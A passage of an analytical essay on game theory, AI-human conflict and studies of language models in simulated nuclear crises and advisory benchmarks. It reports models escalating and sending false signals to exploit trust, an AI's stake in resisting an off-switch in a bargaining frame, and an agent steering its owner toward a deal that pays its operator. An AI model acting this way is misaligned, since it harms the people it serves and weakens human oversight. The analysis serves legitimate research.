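Better reasoning could remove some of these disagreements, but only if the side making the mistake is the one that improves. An AI system that estimates its own strength perfectly can still end up in a war with people who misjudge that strength.

Power shifts may be harder to deal with. AI systems improve, sometimes suddenly, as developers use more data and computing power, and they could improve faster if they begin to build their successors. Humanity would then be in the position of the declining state, with a reason to fight early. Some compromises would also shift the balance of power, leaving the side that concedes with less to bargain with next time. For example, an AI system that agrees to an off-switch becomes weaker, and people who let an AI system improve itself become weaker relative to it.

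If a war did start, the two sides might still want to limit it. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one does, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Limiting the war makes sense for a side only if it thinks there is at least an even chance that the other will do the same. Human enemies can expect this of each other because both have cities, borders and civilians, and each can see which lines the other is likely to respect. AI systems may have none of these, and their data centres may be in the middle of human cities. More calculation may not help the two sides predict each other's limits, just as it may not help players in Schelling's game of naming the same number.

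Goldstein suggests remedies for each problem. For disagreements about strength, he recommends better tests of AI capabilities, more research into how AI systems work internally, and war games. For power shifts, he suggests limiting how fast capabilities grow and preventing AI systems from improving other AI systems. To create lines that both sides could respect, he proposes separating military from civilian AI systems, or even giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica. He also suggests including AI systems in democratic institutions and giving them property and contract rights, so that they would lose trade by fighting.

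Limits on growth directly address the problem that foresight makes worse, but they work only if each side can check that the other is complying. Some of the other remedies could conflict. Goldstein wants AI systems to analyse information as people do, so that the two sides agree about the odds. He also suggests building systems that think very differently from each other, so that they can't easily combine against people. But systems that all reasoned like people would presumably understand each other better too, which could make combining easier. Giving them territory or property would add to their power, which could cause the shift he wants to prevent.

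### Committing before thinking

In chicken, a player can gain by committing first, provided the other player sees the commitment in time. Both players therefore have a reason to hurry, which leaves less time to think. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that this could lead to disaster. He is concerned with agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions, and so disregard whether an opponent maliciously created the choices they face. Once an opponent has made an irrevocable threat, such an agent gives in if resisting would be worse. An opponent who expects this has a reason to make the threat.

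Suppose two AI systems are playing the earlier territorial game of chicken. Each can commit to mobilising now or take a minute to think. If one commits while the other is thinking, the one that commits gets 5 and the other backs down and gets 1. If both commit, they get 0 each. If both think, they reach a peaceful settlement worth 3 to each. If q is the probability that the other system commits, committing is worth 5(1 − q) on average and thinking is worth q + 3(1 − q), so committing is better whenever q is less than 2/3. Two systems that each put q at 1/2 would both commit and get 0, the worst outcome.

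Much less dramatic commitments could cause the same problem. One system might bind itself to accept no less than 0.6 of some resource, and the other no less than 0.45. Those demands add up to 1.05, so the systems can't reach a deal even though they are only 0.05 apart. Kokotajlo suggests that building AGI and letting it modify itself may put us in this kind of situation.

One response is that a system intelligent enough to be dangerous would also be intelligent enough to avoid a trap as obvious as a commitment race. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* made this claim about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, but in April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The author still thinks the proposed method might stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating to disaster, assuming both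 sides take part in the race.

General intelligence may not help much if the important choice comes before a system has had time to use it. Recognising the problem in advance would help. Both sides could agree on a waiting period before commitments bind, so that each could see the other's commitments and withdraw its own. They would still have to prevent a new race to commit when the period ended. A system could also decide beforehand never to reward an opponent for committing before talks began, but if both sides adopted incompatible versions of this rule, they could end up in the same deadlock.

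### Cooperation over many rounds

Most relationships require cooperation more than once. The earlier threshold for the repeated prisoner's dilemma is a special case of a general rule. Let T be the payoff for defecting alone, R the payoff for mutual cooperation and P the payoff for mutual defection. A player values a point in the next round at δ times a point now. Suppose again that both players cooperate until one defects, then both defect in every later round.

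Defecting gains a player T − R once and loses R − P in every later round. Adding up the later losses gives (R − P) × δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation can last if this is at least T − R, which is the same as requiring

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the earlier payoffs, this gives (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5, as before. In that case δ was only the chance of another round, but it can also include impatience. A player who values the next round at 0.8 of this one and expects it to happen with probability 0.6 has a δ of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, which is below 0.5, so the player would gain by defecting.

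A good reasoner can use this formula to work out when cooperation can last. Cooperation may still not happen, because defecting in every round is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are. The formula also doesn't apply if both players know which round is the last.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, tested how language models respond to these conditions. In each round, every player either attacked or did nothing, and the game ended as soon as anyone attacked. The best outcome for a player was attacking alone, followed by peace, then mutual attack, and finally holding back while another player attacked. The prompt gave this ranking but no numbers.

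Every game stopped after ten rounds. In the basic version, two copies of a model played without being told this. Other versions added a third player, told the players the number of rounds, or let them send non-binding public messages. Each model played each version 20 times, for a total of 320 games. The table shows how often the games ended in war.

| Model | Basic version | Three players | Known last round | Messages |
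| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81% | 100% | 43% |

More players mean more opportunities for someone to attack, so the rate of war could have risen even if each player had behaved as before. But the players also became more aggressive. About 49% attacked at some point in the basic version, compared with 62% with three players.

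Knowing which round was last had the largest effect. Attacking in round 10 is better whatever the other player does, so theory predicts a war by then. Yet 60 of the 80 wars began in the first round. Gemini and GPT-5 explained their early attacks by reasoning backwards from round 10, as players can in the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma.

That argument doesn't always work in Chupilkin's game, because an attacker also gives up the payoffs from later rounds. Suppose peace has lasted until round 9, both players will attack in round 10, and they earn nothing after the game ends. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, attacking alone in round 9 earns 5 and waiting earns 3 + 1 = 4, so attacking is better. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, attacking alone earns 4 and waiting earns 3 + 2 = 5, so two players who trusted each other could keep the peace through round 9. Both sets of payoffs fit the ranking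 in the prompt. The models responded to an important change in the rules, but they may have done so by repeating a famous argument without checking that it applied.

The messages had a more encouraging effect. Wars in which both players attacked fell from 27 in the basic version to 7 with messages. The messages couldn't have shown which player was tougher, but both players preferred peace to mutual attack, and talking helped them coordinate on peace. One GPT-5 player proposed that anyone who wanted to attack should announce it a round in advance. However, the messages did little for players who held back while the other attacked, which was the worst outcome for a player. There were 25 of these one-sided wars in the basic version and 27 with messages.

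### Ability or inclination

The basic version of the game has no single right answer, so the table shouldn't be read as a ranking of how well the models reason about conflict. Take the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and suppose there is a 90% chance of another round after each peaceful one. Lasting peace is then worth 30 points, and a player should hold back if it sees even a 4% chance that the other will keep holding back. If the chance of another round is only 50%, lasting peace is worth 6 points, and the player needs to be more than 50% confident. A model that always attacks and a model that never does could both be reasoning well from different assumptions about how long the game will last.

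The change in the models' behavior between versions is better evidence of capability. All four fought at least as often when Chupilkin added a player, and they fought in every game when he announced the last round. This suggests that they noticed what had changed and understood some of its importance, even if they were partly recalling the argument about early rounds. The large differences between models in the basic version are better evidence of disposition, because all the models had the same rules and information. Even then, a model might attack because it expects the other player to attack or because it cares little about what happens to that player, and the choice alone doesn't show which.

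The models' written reasons give a little evidence about why they chose as they did. GPT-5 wrote about avoiding the worst outcome, and Sonnet wrote about signalling cooperation and testing whether it could last. But Chupilkin warns against treating these explanations as direct evidence of what caused the choices. A model can give a sensible explanation for a choice it would have made without that reasoning.

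The results do not show that stronger models are more peaceful. GPT-5 fought more often than the smaller GPT-5 Mini in every version except the one in which both always fought. The difference in the basic version was small enough to be due to chance, but with messages GPT-5 fought 90% of the time and GPT-5 Mini 30%. Georgousis and colleagues similarly found that Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking cooperated less with copies of itself than two older Claude models did. The developers changed many things between these models, so neither comparison shows that better reasoning caused the difference.

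Sonnet's record also shows how much peacefulness can depend on the situation. It never attacked in the basic version, but it always ended up at war when it knew which round was last. A developer who had tested it only in the basic version would have been badly misled about how it would behave under a contract with a fixed end date.

In all of these games, the players were copies of the same model, so Sonnet's zero in the basic version shows only that it kept the peace with another Sonnet. GPT-5 would probably have attacked an equally restrained player in the first round, and better reasoning by that player would not have made GPT-5 more peaceful. At best, the player could have learned to expect the attack and attacked too.

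## Deterrence and crisis decisions

A player who expects an attack can threaten to punish the attacker instead of striking first. Deterrence means preventing an action by making those considering it expect to lose more than they would gain. States with nuclear weapons have relied on deterrence since the Cold War.

Suppose a state is thinking of seizing a border province. It would gain 10 if the victim didn't punish it and lose 40 if the victim did. If q is the probability of punishment, attacking is worth 10(1 − q) − 40q on average, or 10 − 50q. Holding back is worth 0, so the state holds back once it thinks punishment is more than 20% likely.

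The defender can make the punishment more likely or more severe. If the attacker stood to lose 80 instead of 40, a probability of just over 11% would be enough to deter them. Nuclear threats can therefore work even when they aren't very believable. But no punishment, however severe, deters an attacker who is certain it won't happen.

The threshold also depends on what the attacker expects if it does nothing. If it is losing a dispute that ends tomorrow, and losing has a payoff of −30, attacking is better as long as 10 − 50q is greater than −30, so the defender would have to make punishment more than 80% likely. If the attacker instead sees a 10% chance that the defender will strike even if it holds back, and being struck has a payoff of −40, holding back is worth −4 and the threshold rises from 20% to 28%. A deterrent threat works better when the attacker also believes it will be safe if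 it holds back.

A state can also use threats to make an opponent withdraw or hand something over, which strategists call compellence. Such a threat works only if the opponent gives something up, whereas deterrence only requires the opponent to go no further.

### Credibility and seeming irrational

A nuclear threat is hard to believe because carrying it out could bring a nuclear attack in return, and destroying an enemy city won't recover a lost province. An attacker who reasons this way will put q close to zero. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises Schelling as arguing that weapons alone don't make a threat credible, so a state also has to show resolve and bind itself. For example, it can station troops in the province, so that an attack would kill them and make it hard for the government not to respond.

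Schelling also pointed out that a state can deter an opponent by taking steps that make a crisis more likely to get out of control, without convincing the opponent that it would choose a nuclear war. He called this a threat that leaves something to chance. In the example, a 21% risk of punishment deters the attacker whether the punishment would come from a decision or a mistake.

Seeming irrational can help for a similar reason. Suppose retaliating would hurt the defender so much that no sensible leader would order it. An attacker who is sure that the leader is sensible will attack. But if the attacker sees a 25% chance that the leader is reckless enough to retaliate anyway, attacking is worth 10 − 12.5 = −2.5, so the attacker holds back. A rational leader may cultivate a reputation for recklessness to get this effect. President Nixon's "madman theory" was a version of this idea.

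A reputation for recklessness can also backfire, because a reckless leader might strike without provocation. If the attacker put the chance of that at 10%, holding back would be worth −4, which is worse than the −2.5 it expects from attacking, so it would attack.

### Payne's simulated crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. State Alpha had more nuclear warheads (1,944 to 347), while State Beta had more army divisions (140 to 16).

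On each turn, each model assessed the situation and its opponent, predicted the opponent's next action, and then chose a signal and an action. The signal declared what the model would do, but the action didn't have to match it. Both sides moved at the same time. They could choose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender through sanctions and invasion to a nuclear attack on cities. Payne numbered the actions from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only the descriptions.

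In nine games, the models knew only that play would end within 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns written into the story. The table leaves out wins and losses from games between copies of the same model.

| Model | Open-ended games won | Deadline games won | Actions that matched signals | Average forecasting error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 72% | 85 points |
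| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 75% | 97 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 50% | 149 points |

GPT-5.2 won 0% of its open-ended games and 75% of those with a deadline. With so few games, a split at least this uneven would happen about 6% of the time even if deadlines made no difference. The change in its behaviour is stronger evidence that deadlines mattered. It reached 450, the level of a tactical nuclear strike, in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight of its deadline games. In a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn and wrote that the alternative to using nuclear weapons was "certain strategic defeat".

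The deterrence calculation can explain this. While GPT-5.2 might still recover on a later turn, it had little to lose by holding back, and the risk of retaliation was enough to restrain it. On the last turn, holding back meant losing, so the same risk no longer deterred it.

The scenarios with deadlines also had more alarming stories. In one, the opponent was planning to overthrow the player's government. In another, according to the prompt, success required decisive nuclear action before the opponent finished its preparations. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

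The models often described each other's habits well, but they kept relying on those habits after the situation had changed. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory and inferred from GPT-5.2's failure to act on a nuclear threat that its resolve was cracking. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Claude had relied on how GPT-5.2 behaved when it had time to wait, instead of working out what GPT-5.2 would gain by waiting any longer. Gemini made a similar mistake in two games. Such mistakes are failures of strategic reasoning even if a model's forecasts are usually accurate.

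The average errors are only a rough guide to which model forecast best. Neighbouring actions are mostly 10 points apart in the conventional part of the scale and more than 100 apart near the top. A model therefore gets a larger error for misjudging an opponent's nuclear action by one step than a conventional action by several.

Payne also found that Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but at middle levels it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. He interprets this as building trust to exploit it. However, his appendix is inconsistent about when the opponent saw each signal. According to one passage, the opponent saw the signal only on the next turn, along with the action. If so, a false signal couldn't mislead the opponent about the move it accompanied, though it could still affect the model's reputation.

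### How the rules favoured escalation

No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which models did 45 times, or in about 7% of choices.

Payne finds this alarming, but his scoring rules make it less surprising. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that gained enough territory won outright. One side's gain was always the other's loss, so there was no bargaining range like the one in Fearon's model. A real government might be better off giving up a province to avoid a nuclear war, but a player in this game who conceded could only lose territory. Fighting wore down armies and arsenals, but the rules list no separate penalty for destroyed cities.

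The rules also favored players who used nuclear weapons. Until one side had made a tactical strike, a threat to destroy cities counted as 350 points instead of 850 or 950 when the program calculated territorial gains. The models didn't see these numbers, but they saw how much territory they gained or lost each turn, so they could have learned that escalating could gain them territory.

Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions, and Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred. Those actions include merely announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. For actions at the tactical level or above, his paper gives a de-escalation rate of 18% in one place and 14% (4 out of 28) in another. His online summary, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), gives a different figure, 25%, for tactical use.

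A more serious problem is that these figures measure compellence better than deterrence. If one side warns the other not to go further and the other stays where it is, the warning may have worked, but Payne counts only a step down as success. The same applies to 285 threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that". Opponents de-escalated after 27% of them, but the other 73% include cases in which they stayed at the same level. A better test would count how often opponents did what they had been warned against. Payne also doesn't report how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had taken a nuclear action, so the 25% has no baseline.

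### What the percentages count

News reports have used the study's most quoted figure, 95%, for different results. Payne reports that both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of games (20 of 21), and that at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in the same proportion. At least one side made nuclear signals in every game. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* (2026) also reports tactical use in 20 games. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* applies the figure to nuclear strikes in one sentence and to signalling in another.

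Even the count of games with tactical use may be too high, because Payne's category covers every action at 450 or above, including threats against cities at 850 and 950. A state could make those threats without firing anything, and his appendix suggests that this happened three times before either side had used a nuclear weapon. Only one game, GPT-5.2 against itself, stayed below 450. It lasted all 40 turns, and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

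The 95% figure is the share of games in which at least one choice reached 450, not the share of choices that did. Leaving out final turns, Payne's appendix lists 28 choices at 450 or above out of roughly 600, which is less than 5%. A typical game had about 16 turns, and so about 32 choices. If each choice had an independent 5% chance of reaching 450, about 80% of games would include at least one that did.

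Another well-known figure, 86%, is the share of games (18 of 21) that had at least one accident. The simulation itself produced these accidents. Whenever a model took a nuclear-level action, the program could replace it with one that was one to three steps higher. The chance of this was 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on how likely the model had judged a miscalculation to be. Only the side that had the accident knew about it. Jacobs's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* wrongly attributes the figure to models choosing actions that went beyond what their own reasoning supported.

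The number mostly reflects the program's settings. The 268 nuclear-level actions average about 13 per game, and with a 10% chance of an accident each time, 13 such actions would produce at least one accident in 75% of games. The models' behaviour afterwards is more informative. None of them told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although Payne had prompted them to consider it. They also tended to treat their opponents' accidents as deliberate.

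This mechanism caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear attacks. In one game it chose a final warning, at 950, and in the other it chose several tactical strikes, at 725. The program raised both to 1,000. In the second game GPT-5.2 had also signalled 725, so its choice matched its signal. Payne writes in a few footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose 1,000, but he explains in the main text that it didn't. Both accidents happened on the final turn of games that GPT-5.2 appears to have won, so they may also have contributed to its record in deadline games.

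Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war, on turn 4 of the scenario in which the prompt called for decisive nuclear action.

Payne also gave the leaders some of their personality traits. He described President Alpha as cautious, intellectual and concerned with his image, and Premier Beta as unpredictable, cunning and dramatic, with a high tolerance for risk. Some of the most striking quotations repeat these descriptions. For example, Gemini wrote that its "intuitive and dramatic style" was a tool for unpredictability. Payne calls Gemini "The Madman".

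Payne replies that every model played both leaders and kept its own way of playing. This is a reasonable defence of his comparison between models, since GPT-5.2 never described unpredictability as a strategy, while Gemini did so on 29% of its turns. It is a weaker defence of his results on the overall level of aggression, because every game had one leader whom he had described as willing to take high risks.

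### Why the models escalate

Language models also escalated in earlier wargames. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put models in charge of invented countries, and most escalated, often suddenly and without a clear pattern. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. That year, Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Those models are long out of date, but researchers still disagree about why they behaved this way.

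Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, blame the text that models are trained on. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to end a nuclear war or accept defeat. Governments also overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing these statements. Officials express their doubts in private, so those doubts don't appear in the training text. A model trained on the public record could therefore overestimate how ready leaders are to use these weapons.

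A study by Touchent, described in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), fits this explanation. Touchent found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese instead of English. Japanese writing about nuclear weapons presumably differs from American writing, but changing the language may affect a model's reasoning in other ways too.

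All three of Payne's models had presumably learned from much of the same strategic literature, so the public record can't fully explain their behavior. Claude playing itself reached a knockout in seven turns, while GPT-5.2 playing itself stayed below nuclear use for forty. Payne suspects that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward the answers that human raters prefer, gave GPT-5.2 a preference for restraint that a deadline could overcome. He says nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this. Panda and Reddie attribute nearly the opposite idea to him, that this kind of training makes models more likely to escalate.

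League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suggest that escalation may come from the objectives players are given. They had AI players run two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. At first the players set their own aims, and they carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When Red was then given new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war, this time without any demonstrations. Finally, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

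Telling Red to win probably affects the deterrence calculation in the same way as a deadline. A continuing stalemate can be acceptable to a player without a fixed aim, but it is a failure for a player who has to settle the dispute on its own terms, so that player will accept a higher risk of punishment to avoid it. If so, a model used as an adviser might recommend more escalation to an official who asks how to win a crisis than to one who asks what to do about it.

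League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they stress that their results can't settle the dispute. Their players also described their moves freely, while Payne's chose from a list. A list with many steps of nuclear escalation might itself encourage players to use them. To separate the effect of the list from the effect of an instruction to win, an experimenter could run the same models through one crisis in all four combinations. If the models fought only when told to win, with or without the list, that would support League and Dawson.

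Such a result wouldn't rule out Panda and Reddie's explanation. Once a model has a reason to win, its training data may determine whether it produces a nuclear threat or a trade embargo. Payne's models also behaved very differently from one another in the same open-ended scenarios, which suggests that objectives alone don't explain their choices.

Others think the models lack something that people have. Payne suggests that fear may help maintain the human taboo against using nuclear weapons, and that models don't feel this fear. Jacobs quotes Tong Zhao of Princeton University, who suspects that models may not understand the stakes in the way people do. But nothing was really at stake in these games, and League and Dawson note that wargames also make human players too eager to act. We can't tell how much of the escalation is specific to AI without results from people playing Payne's game under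 the same rules.

### Asking models for nuclear advice

Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI tested models as advisers instead of players. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. In 76 of them, a nuclear-armed state is in a crisis, and the model recommends one of five responses: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The other 75 are about arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, and whether to build nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences that affect the framing. They gave each prompt to each of eight models five times, with the options in random order.

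*Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), an announcement by Scale AI, reports the combined share of answers in the crisis scenarios that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use. This share ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Every model recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

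This doesn't necessarily conflict with Payne's results. If each choice had a 2% chance of being nuclear use, a game with 32 choices would include nuclear use about 48% of the time. Payne's players also competed for territory over many turns, while Jensen and colleagues asked for a single recommendation and kept no score.

The models answered each crisis prompt five times and gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the prompts.

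| Model | Same answer all five times | Both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

The 43% is less bad than it sounds, because a model that gave its preferred answer 85% of the time would give it five times in a row only 44% of the time. The researchers also used a setting that allows considerable random variation. The last column is more worrying, because it shows how often an official who asked twice might get a nuclear recommendation once and a non-nuclear one the other time. But consistency doesn't make a model cautious, since Gemini was the most consistent of the eight and also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

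The recommendations also depended on which country the model was advising. On average, models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, an earlier CSIS benchmark on foreign policy in general, found that older models recommended more escalation for the United States, Britain and France than for China and Russia. The two benchmarks used different questions, so the contrast doesn't show that the pattern has reversed in newer models.

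The differences between countries may not be a bias either. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, so a good adviser might suggest such a threat to Pakistan more often than to a country with stronger conventional forces. In a follow-up check, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. A strategic reasoner should take such facts into account. But changing a country's name changes many facts at once, and the benchmark can't show whether a model responded to the relevant ones or repeated what people usually write about that country.

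Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect. It raised the rate of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, and had no statistically significant effect on the other five models. GPT-5.2 changed much less here than in Payne's deadline games. Jensen and colleagues added words about danger but no deadline or losing score, so GPT-5.2 may respond more to the prospect of certain defeat than to alarming language, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to establish this.

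A model that was cautious in a crisis was not always cooperative elsewhere. Claude was among the least forceful in the crisis scenarios but refused arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven models. GLM and Gemini refused about 70% of the time. But the models could choose only between cooperating and not cooperating. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of these questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Negotiators often make such proposals in real arms talks, so the refusal rates are weak evidence of how a model would advise one.

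The models recommended against building nuclear weapons at least 99% of the time, whatever the scenario or country. That may be good advice in every case, or the models may be applying a rule without considering the situation. Jensen and colleagues' scenarios can't distinguish between these explanations.

The benchmark has no correct answers and no comparison with human experts, so it measures models' dispositions rather than their skill. It also doesn't test how a model's advice affects the person who receives it. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) quotes Payne as saying that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos, but that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions. An official might immediately dismiss a model's suggestion to make a nuclear threat, or might start to see it as a normal option. Jensen and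 colleagues leave that question to future experiments with people.

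## Governance: AI strategic advice and the actors who use it

A model's advice may change what officials do in a crisis, even if they don't have to follow it. Armed forces mostly use AI in decision-support systems that leave the final choice to people, as Messmer explains in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025). Rautenbach describes these systems in *Play to prevent* (2025) as tools that provide recommendations, predictions or strategic assessments.

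Public evidence shows that armed forces use language models, but little about what they use them for. Axios reported that the US military used Claude during its raid on the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, but not what Claude did. It may have suggested plans or only summarised documents. Elon Musk's company xAI has also agreed to let the US military use its Grok model in classified systems.

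According to an analysis from Fudan University, National Security Memorandum 11 gives the US defence department and intelligence agencies 120 days to update their procurement rules so that they can quickly adopt advanced models from several companies. Officials could then put the same question to several models and treat disagreement as a useful warning. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the advice was right, because the models have learned from much of the same writing on strategy.

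### Shaping a decision without making it

In the earlier deterrence example, a state should attack only if it thinks punishment is less than 20% likely. Suppose the true probability is 25% and an adviser puts it at 15%. An official who trusts the estimate will attack, even though the adviser never recommended an attack and the official did the rest of the reasoning correctly.

An adviser can also leave out an option, and an official shown only a blockade, an air strike and doing nothing may never think of offering inspections. The official's question matters too, since League and Dawson's players used nuclear weapons in war only after being told to settle the dispute on their own side's terms.

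People can correct an adviser if they have time and some independent reason for doubt. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought it unlikely that the Americans would attack with only five, and he knew the system was new, so he did not report an attack. Sunlight had set off the false alarm. Petrov was reasoning strategically when he asked what a real attacker would do.

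Someone who relies on AI to predict opponents may get worse at predicting them without it, and may not have time to try. Rautenbach recounts testimony from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that produced lists of targets in Gaza. They said people sometimes spent as little as 20 seconds on a target and checked only that the target was male. The testimony remains largely unverified, and choosing targets is not strategy. But if the testimony is accurate, a human decision can add very little to a machine's recommendation.

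AI could also give leaders more time to decide and de-escalate, according to Messmer, because it could analyse early-warning data faster and more fully than people can. But she notes that very little data from nuclear crises exists to train such a system on. To address this uncertainty, Rautenbach proposes running the same wargame many times with human players, with and without AI support. That would measure how AI advice affects people, which the experiments with models playing each other could not do.

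In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, and Messmer suggests extending this to all nuclear-armed states. The wording of the US government's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review went further, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as to carrying it out. But an aide who reads out a model's assessment would satisfy that promise. Foreign inspectors can't easily check who or what wrote a president's briefing, so a promise about advice would be much harder to verify than a limit on missiles.

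### When one side has better advice

In Anthropic's Project Deal, people with the stronger model got better prices and hardly noticed the difference. States would have more at stake. Suppose an AI adviser raises state A's chance of winning a war from 0.4 to 0.65 without state B knowing. Their estimates of that chance then differ by 0.25, which rules out a deal if each side's loss from fighting is 0.1, as in the earlier example. Like Japan in 1904, A might be unable to prove its advantage without revealing its plans.

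Such a lead may not last long. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimated in December 2026 that Chinese AI was six to seven months behind American AI. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that China is stealing the models, which would give its government more extensive access to them than the US government has. Even a six-month lead would be long enough to negotiate a treaty or win a short war.

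AI companies can use their strongest models before anyone else can. A company could ask an unreleased model how to weaken a proposed safety law while the officials drafting it had only the public version. A faction within a government could use such a model against its colleagues, for example to work out which generals or legislators to win over and in what order. Giving regulators, legislatures and courts early access to the same models would reduce this advantage, but it would also give thieves more places to steal the models from.

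Rules for agents that bargain on behalf of ordinary people have mostly concerned disclosure. The EU's AI Act requires developers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. California prohibits using a bot to mislead people about whether it is human in order to sell them something online. Neither rule requires anyone to tell a buyer how good the seller's agent is, or whether the buyer's own agent is working for someone else.

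Suppose an agent can buy its owner a desk worth $300 to her for $200 from one shop, or a desk worth $320 to her for $260 from another. She would gain $100 from the first desk and $60 from the second. But if the first shop pays the agent's operator a 2% commission and the second pays 10%, the operator earns $4 from the first desk and $26 from the second. An agent built to maximise the operator's income would recommend the second desk, which leaves the owner $40 worse off than the first.

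A duty of loyalty would make this unlawful. Human agents such as estate agents and lawyers often have such a duty, and in *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) considers how agency law might apply to AI. He doubts that monitoring and incentives, the usual ways of keeping agents loyal, will work well when an agent acts very fast and nobody can interpret its decisions. The duty also protects only the agent's owner, so a perfectly loyal agent would still take advantage of a weaker agent on the other side. A marketplace could instead give both sides the same model, so that neither had to pay for an upgrade that the other would match.

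### Whether safety frameworks test the skill

Developers' safety frameworks and the EU's rules mostly address dangers related to strategic reasoning, without testing it directly. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models (2025) lists four risks for developers of the most capable models to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The code defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It defines harmful manipulation as "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" that targets large populations or people making high-stakes decisions.

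An AI system that helped a government make a credible threat against a weaker neighbour could be dangerous without raising either concern, because it would be under its user's control and might not deceive anyone. The code lists long-horizon planning, forecasting and strategising among the capabilities that developers should consider as sources of risk, but it sets no separate test or threshold for them.

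Developers' frameworks have a similar gap. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, covering models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings. Google DeepMind also considers whether a model has enough situational awareness and stealth to undermine human control. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical dangers, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but mentions long-range autonomy only as an area for further research.

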